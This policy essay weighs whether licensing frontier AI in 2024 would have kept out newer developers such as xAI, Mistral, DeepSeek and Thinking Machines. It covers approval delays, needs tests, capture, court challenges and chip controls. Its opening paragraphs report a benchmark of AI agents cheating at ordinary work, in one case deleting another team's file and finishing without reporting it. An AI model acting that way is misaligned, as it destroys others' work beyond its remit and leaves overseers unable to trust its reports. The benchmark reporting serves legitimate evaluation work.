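The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

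xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Only one of the 20 models did worse than Grok, and it was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8 per cent. If a regulator had set a pass mark on this test, any mark low enough to keep out Grok 4.7 would have kept out Gemini 3.8 Flash too.

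Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models fared worst. They did badly as a group, and InternetUA puts models from Moonshot, Nvidia and the Chinese company Z.ai near the bottom, but the two models with the highest rates have closed weights. One reason for caution about the ranking is that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The results also describe 2026 models, so they are weak evidence of whether xAI would have passed a test in 2024, when agents could do much less and no such benchmark existed.

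### Guarding weights that the company means to publish

Mistral and DeepSeek won much of their following by publishing their model weights. A licence would have required them to protect the weights only until the regulator approved publication, so it would not have banned open release outright.

However, the duty to keep monitoring a model and respond to new risks is much less effective after the model is published. DeepSeek cannot update copies of V3 on other people's computers, and a regulator that revoked DeepSeek's licence could not recall them.

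Because users can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published, a regulator could have tested the model without them. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and released the original model after finding that even this version stayed below the level its framework treats as high risk. An applicant that passed such a test could publish its weights regardless of its safeguards. One that failed could still sell access through its own servers, where it can block dangerous requests.

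DeepSeek would probably have passed in 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI had rated o1 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, and its policy allowed the release of models at that level. R1 came close to o1 in mathematics and programming. If R1 was no better than o1 at biology, it would have been under OpenAI's limit even with its safeguards removed.

The regulator could also have asked what a release would add to the models already available. The US Commerce Department took this approach in a July 2024 report on open weights, and concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them. That month Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, and Mistral published those of Mistral Large 2 a day later. DeepSeek's V3 almost exactly matched Llama 3.1's score on MMLU. With Llama already online, refusing Mistral or DeepSeek would have done little for public safety. But this argument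 holds only if the regulator had approved Llama 3.1, which would itself have needed a licence under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator had refused Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek would each have been asking to publish the strongest open model in the world.

A third possibility is to leave the dangerous knowledge out. In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute removed texts on dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the subject through 10,000 steps of further training. A regulator could have made this a condition of open release, but in 2024 nobody had shown that it worked. A large model might also deduce more of the missing information or look it up.

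For Mistral and DeepSeek, the rule on weights would have restricted how they released their models more than whether they could train them. Mistral could have tolerated being refused permission to release weights, because it already sold Mistral Large only as a service, but DeepSeek would have lost more. The rule's effect is less clear as open models improve, because a test that assumes no safeguards gets harder to pass with every gain in capability.

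### How strict could the standard be?

If officials applying the senators' framework had accepted common industry practice as sufficient, any entrant that could write policies for the framework's four programmes would have passed, including xAI with its eight-page draft. Licensing on those terms would have stopped none of the entrants and done little to improve safety.

The drug industry shows how bad common practice can be. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before companies could sell a new drug, which is why *Certified Safe* tells the story.

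Frontier AI has no equivalent of a toxicity test. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges for its own scheme, including writing a complete list of requirements and finding experiments that reliably show a model meets them. If the law had required such proof anyway, the incumbents would have failed along with the entrants. The Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran controlled trials with people to measure how much its flagship model helps them do harm, and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Even OpenAI, which the reviewers ranked first for risk assessment, finished outside testing only after its staff had been using the model widely.

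The US government has since shown that a strict official can stop an incumbent. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. The department later lifted the restrictions. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Officials were worried about the models' capabilities, especially in hacking. A standard based on such concerns restricts the most capable models most, so it would have been less likely to stop most entrants than the leaders.

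Between the two extremes, a regulator could set broad principles and judge how each company meets them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting this way and moving to specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date, and companies may do only what the rules literally require. The recommendation is based on the assumptions that developers know more than officials about making models safe and can cope with not knowing exactly what the regulator will want.

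That second assumption suits Google better than a company with ten employees. A start-up would probably prefer a list, even a demanding one, because it could budget for the list and show it to investors. But principles make allowances for the limits of small companies. The European code's rule on outside testing, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), excuses a developer that has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. In 2024 there were few such evaluators, and the incumbents already worked with them.

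### Would they have done more for a licence?

The scores above describe companies that did not need a licence, so defenders of licensing can reply that a low score does not show a company would have failed to get one. On this view, xAI would have produced a framework and a set of tests if it had needed them to get permission to train Grok-3.

There is good evidence that the entrants would have met standards that required a document or a test. xAI published the first draft of its safety framework on the day its Seoul promise fell due. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI and four incumbents published or expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. xAI could also have afforded to comply, since even a $50 million bill would have been less than 1 per cent of what it had raised before it trained Grok-3. In August 2024, Musk publicly supported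 a Californian bill that would have required safety plans and audits.

The reply is weaker when the standard concerns conduct. xAI's index score fell by almost half in the six months to July 2026, although the company had a published framework throughout. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the incumbents Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped earlier voluntary commitments to pause development. These retreats support the case for making the standards compulsory, but they also suggest that a company would do what the licence checked and little else. A regulator that read xAI's framework would have got a better framework, but to get a safety team with the power to stop a release, it would have had to ask who held that power and then check whether they used it.

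Some requirements also take longer to meet. A company can hire testers and write a policy in a few months, but it cannot secure its data centre against a well-organised gang that quickly, and no company could have guaranteed a model that resists jailbreaks in 2024, however hard it tried. Outside review also depends on how much work the reviewers can take on. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Their response will show how many can find one when they have to.

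If the standard had been moderate and the companies had known in advance what it required, Thinking Machines would have had the least work to do to meet it. Mistral and DeepSeek could have caught up on testing, though their open releases would have been subject to conditions. Safe Superintelligence is impossible to score, but nothing suggests that it would have refused to comply. xAI would have been the most likely to have its first application refused or returned with a list of corrections in 2024. It could have afforded to make them all, so it would mainly have lost time while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI.

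## Would delay, official discretion or a limit on numbers have kept them out?

If xAI had waited six months for permission to train Grok-3, the model would have come out in August 2025, about six weeks after the company actually released its successor. After an eighteen-month wait, it would have come out in August 2026, too late to compete with the leaders. xAI had enough money to survive either delay. But a licensing regime that also required applicants to prove that another developer was needed, or that capped the number of licences, could have excluded late entrants such as Thinking Machines however safe their models were.

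### How long approval takes elsewhere

*Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Salvador takes this as a sign that regulators and companies get faster as they gain experience.

*Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024), the source of those figures, points to other causes. Across 1,355 new products, the median time from first submission to approval was 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012. The FDA had built up a backlog in the late 1980s because it was short of money, and the fees paid for faster reviews. The agency also began to accept less evidence, sometimes one clinical trial where it had previously wanted two. An AI regulator with enough staff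 could therefore be fast from the start, but some of the FDA's speed came from requiring less evidence.

Review times also became more predictable. The middle half of them spanned a range of 23.6 months before the 1992 law and has spanned 4.1 months since 2012. A founder who has to order chips in advance would care about predictability almost as much as the median review time.

An AI review could be quicker than a drug review, because there would be few applicants and the regulator could start work while the developer was still planning. But the regulator might first have to write a rule for a new kind of model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out the usual American timetable: up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a draft, 30 to 180 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a final review. These steps can take a year, not counting drafting, although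 Congress can exempt an agency from much of the process.

Six and eighteen months are reasonable delays to test. The FDA aims to review the most urgent drugs within six months, and its median review time for ordinary drugs between 1980 and 2022 was 18.2 months.

### Six or eighteen months for Grok-3

Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month ban on developing more advanced models. The company had released Grok-1 by November (Fortune, 2023). xAI says it developed the model in four months, so by that account a six-month delay would have lasted longer than the whole project.

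The company built its data centre just as fast. Training began on part of the Memphis site in July 2024, and all 100,000 chips were running by early September, 122 days after work started, according to Fortune (2024). Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days from the arrival of the first rack of machines to the start of training.

Musk announced in January 2025 that Grok-3's main training run was complete (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). If the run took about 136 days, it began in August 2024. The table shows what would have happened if xAI had applied only when its chips were ready and had then done everything else at the speed it actually did.

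| | No wait | Six months | Eighteen months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training begins | August 2024 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Grok-3 comes out | February 2025 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Latest application date that avoids any delay | August 2024 | February 2024 | February 2023 |
| Rental value of the chips during the wait, at $2 an hour | None | $0.9 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Compute needed to match Grok-3 by its release | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

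If licensing took six months, xAI would have had to apply in February 2024 to avoid being delayed. At that point it had disclosed only $135 million of funding and had not begun work in Memphis. If licensing took eighteen months, it would have had to apply a month before the company existed. A regulator could reduce this problem by approving the company and its plans first and inspecting the data centre later. But under Salvador's scheme, the application has to describe both the model and the security of the place where it will be trained.

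The last row of the table again assumes that the compute needed to match a given model halves every eight months. On that assumption, a competitor could have matched Grok-3 by August 2026 with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, so it would not have needed a licence. xAI could have updated its methods while it waited, but if it changed the design much, the regulator might have required a new application.

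Grok 3 was a strong model at its release. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 75.4 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, without extended reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53.6 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65 per cent. An early version of Grok 3 also led a popular ranking by user votes. A six-month delay would have erased that lead. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and claimed the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

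xAI could have used its chips while it waited for a licence. In about 30 days, the Memphis data centre could have trained a model with just under 10^26 FLOP, which xAI could have sold in the meantime. It could also have rented the chips out, as it agreed to do with the whole site in 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Delay would mainly have set xAI back against its competitors, and some investors might have stayed out of its December 2024 funding round if it did not yet have a licence.

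Waiting for a license would have put xAI further behind if its rivals had not had to wait too. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, xAI might have been the only company waiting. At 10^25, OpenAI and Google would also have needed permission for their new models, though they could have kept selling their older ones.

Mistral was more vulnerable to delay at the lower threshold. A six-month wait would have moved the release of Mistral Large from February to August 2024, after Meta made the weights of Llama 3.1, a stronger model, freely available. Meta would have had to wait too, but it could have withstood a longer delay. Delay would have hurt Safe Superintelligence least, because it had no release date.

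### Evidence from privacy law and banking

A licence requirement could also have deterred founders and investors before anyone applied. Two other changes in regulation give some idea of how large that effect might be.

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in Europe and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals each week fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent. The study covered only the first few months under the law, so some of the drop could be investment that investors had brought forward or postponed.

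*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined about four million apps in Google's store and estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Many of these apps earned little, so a modest legal cost could make them not worth keeping.

The AI entrants could have survived a funding cut of the size in the first study. If every round had been 39.6 per cent smaller, Mistral would have raised about €296 million by the end of 2023 instead of €490 million, still many times the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP. xAI's $6 billion round of May 2024 would have shrunk to about $3.6 billion, enough for the first 100,000 chips but with little left over. That would have slowed xAI without stopping it. The missing deals are a bigger concern, because the companies in those deals may have raised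 nothing.

American banking shows that a licence can be open to anyone who qualifies and still attract almost no applicants. Before the financial crisis, founders opened more than 100 banks a year, but between 2011 and 2013 they opened only a handful. Regulators had become stricter, and in 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation extended the period of closer supervision and higher capital requirements for new banks from three years to seven.

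Regulation probably explains only a minority of the fall in new US banks after the 2008 financial crisis. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), by the Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich, used data from 1976 to 2013 to model decisions to open a bank. It estimated that at least 75 per cent of the decline would have happened without any change in the rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. In 2016 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation cut the period of closer supervision for new banks from seven years back to three, but new banks remained far rarer than before the crisis.

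If entry depends mainly on expected profit, conditions favoured entry into frontier AI in 2024, unlike banking in 2011. Investors who valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when it had no product were already accepting a large chance of losing everything, and a predictable licence would have added little to that risk. A licence could be a greater obstacle for a founder seeking a first $100 million, especially in a year when enthusiasm for AI had faded.

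### Why established companies wait less

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter's research on the FDA applies more directly to companies with billions of dollars. *Protection without Capture* (2004) models a regulator that learns about a product over time and has to choose when to approve it. Waiting lets the regulator learn more and lowers the risk that the public will blame it for approving a harmful product, but patients and companies complain about the delay. The regulator approves the product once it expects the drawbacks of waiting longer to outweigh the benefits.

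In this model, large and old companies can get faster approval even from a regulator that doesn't want to favour them. A company that submits many products becomes familiar, so the regulator needs less new information to trust the next one. Early products can also get faster approval, because fewer patients demand a fifth drug for a disease when they can already take the other four. In a 2010 study of FDA records, Carpenter and colleagues found that approval did take longer for drugs that arrived later.

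Money would not have solved this problem for xAI in 2024, because xAI could not have bought a history of dealing with the regulator. Thinking Machines had founders from OpenAI who might have known the process well, but by July 2026 the public already had many models at least as good as Inkling. Under a standards-based licence, both companies would probably have waited longer than Google without any official intending it.

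A regulator could set the same deadline for every applicant, but deadlines have risks. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that companies later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons more often than other drugs. The FDA disputed the analysis. A deadline also doesn't help an applicant much if the regulator can meet it by rejecting the application.

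Carpenter has doubts about applying this kind of regulation to AI at all. As *Certified Safe* reports, he and Carson Ezell argue that approval works best with large samples and well-defined risks, which frontier AI lacks. Without such data, officials would have to rely more on judgement and on a company's reputation.

### Proving a need for another developer

Some licences require applicants to prove more than safety. About 35 American states have certificate-of-need laws, which require a company to convince officials that an area needs certain health facilities before opening or expanding them. These laws were originally meant to stop hospitals from building too much and passing the cost on to patients. Existing providers can usually object to an application, so a newcomer may have to argue its case against future competitors.

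Dipendra Tiwari and Kishor Sapkota applied to open a home-care agency for Nepali-speaking patients in Louisville, Kentucky. A large hospital group opposed them, and the state refused because its formula showed no need for another agency, not because they were unsafe.

*Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care* (Stratmann and Koopman, 2016) found about 30 per cent fewer hospitals per person in states with these laws. It was published by the Mercatus Center, which favours free markets, and it compared states that differ in other ways, so the laws may not have caused the whole gap. Clearer evidence comes from Pennsylvania, which dropped its law in 1996. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) found that more hospitals there began to offer heart surgery and patients moved towards better surgeons, but the cost of the new facilities roughly cancelled out the benefit.

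A needs test would have been hard for Thinking Machines to pass. In July 2026 it would have had to explain why the United States needed Inkling when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were already selling models. Inkling was behind the frontier and so added little danger, which would be a reason to approve it under a standards-based licence, but under a needs test an existing company could cite that gap as a reason to refuse it. Thinking Machines could have replied that few strong American models had open weights, and the result would have depended on whether officials counted that as a need.

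### A fixed number of licences

A cap excludes late applicants even more directly. Suppose the government had issued five licences in 2023 for training above 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta could have taken four. Inflection, which trained a model of about that size in the autumn of 2023, might have taken the fifth. Mistral and xAI would have had to wait for a licence holder to leave or, if the law allowed it, buy a licence. Inflection's licence would have been one of its most valuable assets when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. New York's capped taxi licences sold for more than $1 million each at their peak in the mid-2010s.

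Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) warns of a similar result, calling a licence "an act of exclusion". Tom Wheeler, who wrote it, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. In his experience, licences to use radio frequencies protected their holders from competition, and the industry gradually got rid of the public duties attached to them.

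But the FCC has to limit who may broadcast because radio frequencies are scarce and two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, while one company's training run does not prevent another's. The same essay describes other FCC rules that do not limit numbers. Any device that emits a radio signal has to meet technical standards, and these applied even to Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy. Wheeler prefers these rules to a licence, but they are close to a standards-based licence, and they did not stop new companies from making toys.

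Officials can also exclude a company without a cap if the law lets them refuse a licence whenever they think refusal is in the public interest. xAI's application would have been with the Biden administration in the summer of 2024, when Musk endorsed Donald Trump. The next year, Musk was working for President Trump while suing OpenAI. Nothing shows that officials would have treated either company unfairly, but investors would have had to allow for it. The American government's intervention in model releases in 2026 makes that concern more realistic.

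### Capture by the incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Incumbents have a strong reason to seek it, because each could gain billions if a competitor stayed out, while the public's loss is spread across many people. Incumbents also employ most of the experts. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government.

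Salvador suggests that a regulator short of experts could obtain automated tests from the developers it trusts most. This would save time, but in 2024 those developers would have been the incumbents, so xAI would have had to pass tests written partly by OpenAI. Fees would also make the regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues note concerns that company fees weaken the FDA's independence, and an AI regulator might rely on fees from only ten companies.

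Regulatory capture can also make standards too loose, which would let entrants in. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing convinced the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement while covering up what it knew about unsafe systems. If AI companies had won weak standards for everyone, xAI would have benefited along with OpenAI. The greatest threat to entrants is a rule that only established companies can meet, such as a requirement for several years of safety records.

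In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) opposes licensing as unnecessary and harmful to competition. Zhang argues that people can compare chatbots with each other and with other sources, so competition will deal with much of the chatbots' misinformation and bias. This is less persuasive for the risks behind the 2023 proposals, since competition between chatbots does not protect anyone from a biological weapon that one of them helped to make.

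Defenders of licensing reply that good design can limit capture. Carpenter and the historian David Moss take this view in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which treats capture as a matter of degree. The senators' framework already included conflict-of-interest rules. A law could also have made the regulator publish its tests, give reasons for each refusal and have academics check its work. It could have barred officials from considering how many developers already existed, which would have ruled out a hidden needs test.

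These measures are more useful against favouritism than against the advantages established companies have in Carpenter's model, because an honest official may still trust Google more than a company founded last year. Extra staff for first-time applicants, which Salvador recommends, would help with that. The measures are also less effective while standards are vague. A court or a journalist can see when a regulator has misapplied a numerical limit, but it is much harder to show that it has misjudged whether a company's safety measures are "adequate".

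### What the Constitution would have prevented

An American company that thought it had been unfairly refused a license could have gone to court. Mark and Scher review the legal claims it would likely have made. Scher works at MIRI, which wants strict controls on AI, so they are sympathetic to licensing, but they take the legal risks seriously.

The first protection is ordinary administrative law, which bars an agency from "arbitrary and capricious" action. The agency must consider the evidence and the factors Congress named, and give a reasonable explanation for its decision. It also needs clear authority from Congress, because the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies decide questions of great economic importance themselves. An official who refused xAI because of Musk's politics would have had to invent another reason and defend it.

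A company singled out for worse treatment could also bring a "class-of-one" claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In the leading case, a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, when it had asked her neighbours for 15 feet. Mark and Scher think such a claim would be very unlikely to overturn the refusal of an AI licence, particularly if the regulator had documented the company's failings.

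Due process would have helped incumbents more than entrants. It normally entitles people to notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away something they have a right to. If the regulator had revoked OpenAI's licence, the company could have claimed such a right, much as a driver can when a state suspends a driving licence. A newcomer refused permission to train would have had a weaker case, because courts are unlikely to find that a developer has such a right in a model that does not yet exist. Congress could have narrowed the gap by making every licence expire after a few years.

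Freedom of speech might have given entrants more protection. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence is a "prior restraint", and the government must set clear standards, decide promptly, allow access to a court and prove that a refusal is justified. xAI could have used the requirement to decide promptly to challenge an eighteen-month wait. But Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and text that people produce with a model, but probably not the weights themselves. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the model stayed competitive.

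A needs test or a cap would probably survive a court challenge that did not include a free-speech claim. Courts uphold an economic rule if they can imagine a legitimate reason for it, even if that was not the legislature's real reason. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected Tiwari and Sapkota's challenge to Kentucky's law on this basis, although the judges doubted that the law was good policy. If Congress had limited the number of frontier developers, Thinking Machines would have had little chance of overturning the limit in court.

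## Could an American licence have stopped developers in France and China?

An American licence would not have stopped Mistral from training models in France or DeepSeek from training them in China. It could have kept their apps and paid services away from American customers, but it could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded. Export controls on chips were a bigger obstacle for DeepSeek than a licence would have been, and even those controls seem only to have slowed it.

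### What American law can reach

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 does not specify whether foreign companies would need its licence. Under a separate clause in the text archived by AGORA, Congress should use export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. That clause would not have applied to France.

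The United States can put pressure on a foreign developer in four ways. The table applies to a licence law that would use all four and cover the developer's models.

| Point of control | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the United States | Needs a licence only for runs in American data centres | Trains in China, so needs none |
| American cloud services | Cannot use them for an unlicensed run, but can rent in Europe | Trains on its own machines, so loses little |
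| Sales in the United States | Cannot sell there without a licence | Cannot offer its app or paid service there without a licence |
| American-designed chips | Depends on Nvidia, but France is an ally | Export controls already apply |

Mistral could have avoided a development licence fairly easily. When Microsoft began selling Mistral Large in February 2024, it also agreed to supply computing power to train Mistral's later models. If the law had forbidden American cloud companies to host an unlicensed training run, Mistral could have moved to a European host such as Scaleway, though it might have lost time or had to use fewer chips. The United States could then have threatened to withhold Nvidia chips from that host, but it has been reluctant to treat allies this way. When the Biden administration wrote worldwide limits on chip exports in January 2025, it put France among 18 countries that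 could buy almost freely. The Trump administration dropped those limits in May.

A deployment licence would cover more developers, because any company that wants American customers would have to apply, no matter where it trains its models. Mistral, which sold through Microsoft, probably would have applied. DeepSeek had less reason to. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the journalist Lily Yu in July 2024 that selling cloud services was not the company's main goal. By 2026 the American market may have mattered more to him. The Low Down (2026) published part of an unconfirmed transcript of an investor meeting in which Liang talks of earning a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year and says DeepSeek might later have to depend on such sales.

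Published weights are harder to control than a paid service. Within about ten days of R1's release in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering it from their own data centres. A deployment licence could have forbidden that, leaving many large companies with no convenient way to use R1. But people who had downloaded the weights would have kept them, and anyone else could have found a copy on a foreign website. Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, but Congress did not pass it.

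### What governments did to DeepSeek

Most governments that acted against DeepSeek restricted only their own staff. Insurance Journal (2026) lists Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands among those that barred officials from using it. India's finance ministry told its employees to avoid both DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

Fewer tried to stop the public from using the app. Italy blocked it in January 2025 because DeepSeek had not explained what it did with personal data, and a German data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove it from their stores. In South Korea, new downloads stopped on 15 February, after DeepSeek admitted it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules. People who already had the app could keep using it, Fortune (2025) reported, and the service became available again at the end of April. GZERO Media points out that users can get around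 a national ban with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

New York, Texas and other states banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices early in 2025. Congress then used its defence law for 2026 to make the Pentagon remove any AI developed by DeepSeek, High-Flyer or a company in which High-Flyer owns at least 20 per cent (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the Pentagon, though the defence secretary can grant waivers, for example for research.

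In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek too, and products other companies had built with it. The department made the order public in October. It was worried that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could get sensitive American data (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). A company that runs the weights on its own machines largely avoids that problem, and DeepSeek's open models are still widely available in the United States.

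These bans did not stop private demand for Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often look for a low price, so they do not represent American business as a whole. The figures also predate the order to civilian agencies. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect that order to affect which models private software and cloud companies choose, whereas a deployment licence would have applied to those companies directly.

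### How much did chip controls slow DeepSeek?

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H800, an H100 with slower connections between chips, and could sell it there until the government banned it too a year later. DeepSeek states in its technical report that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. At 2.8 million chip-hours, the run would have taken about 57 days. V3 is poor evidence that chip controls cannot work, because the first version of the controls left a very good chip on sale.

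Later figures suggest that DeepSeek was severely short of computing power. According to minutes of the 2026 investor meeting, described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, it had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. On 20,000 such chips, xAI's training run for Grok-3 would have taken about 680 days instead of the estimated 136. In the minutes, DeepSeek estimates that it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and has used about a twentieth of their computing power.

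DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that the company suspended a further funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors, so the leak was probably real. The chip count is still open to doubt. In late 2024 the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and Liang had a reason to stress what he lacked because he was raising money.

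Money had also become a limit by then. According to the minutes, the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China's best. Liang said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power. Chip controls make this worse because a company that cannot buy the best chips pays more for the same computing.

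Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, but training on them takes longer. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the run took about 10^25 FLOP and finds the claim plausible, although the model is weaker than the leading ones. Cunningham also estimates that the main training run for a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and, in theory, about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Developers also need chips to run finished models. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, it warned that capacity would be limited until Huawei could deliver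 more systems, according to the South China Morning Post.

Cunningham's view is that the controls raise costs and cause delays but no longer decide whether China can build a given model. This fits more of the evidence than Graylin and Rosenwasser's view that the controls failed. They argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of restrictions, and that a government desperate for chips would hardly have discouraged its developers from buying Nvidia's H200, as Beijing did after Washington allowed limited exports. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Chinese researchers at a conference in early 2026 gave their country's developers a less than 20 per cent chance of overtaking companies such as OpenAI within three to five years, and named computing power as the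 main reason.

Diplomacy has also affected the controls. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American government panel approved putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### Could a licence have cut off help from American models?

Entrants abroad learned a great deal from American models. Two of Mistral's founders had helped create Meta's LLaMA. DeepSeek's first large language model, released in November 2023, largely followed LLaMA's design, and Yu said in 2024 that most Chinese companies still copied that design.

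A licence for Meta would not have prevented this. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the lower threshold. DeepSeek mainly borrowed a design that Meta had described in a scientific paper, and none of the 2023 proposals would have required a licence to publish such a paper. By the time Llama 3.1 became the first Llama model above 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek had released V2, which had its own new design.

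Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs, is a more direct kind of help. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid, but it did not publish the evidence. In its paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of using fake accounts to distil Claude, and counted about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek and 3.4 million by Moonshot.

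The White House made a similar accusation in July 2026. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3, but he presented no evidence that the model was trained on Fable's outputs, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who objected that nobody owns the copyright in a model's outputs.

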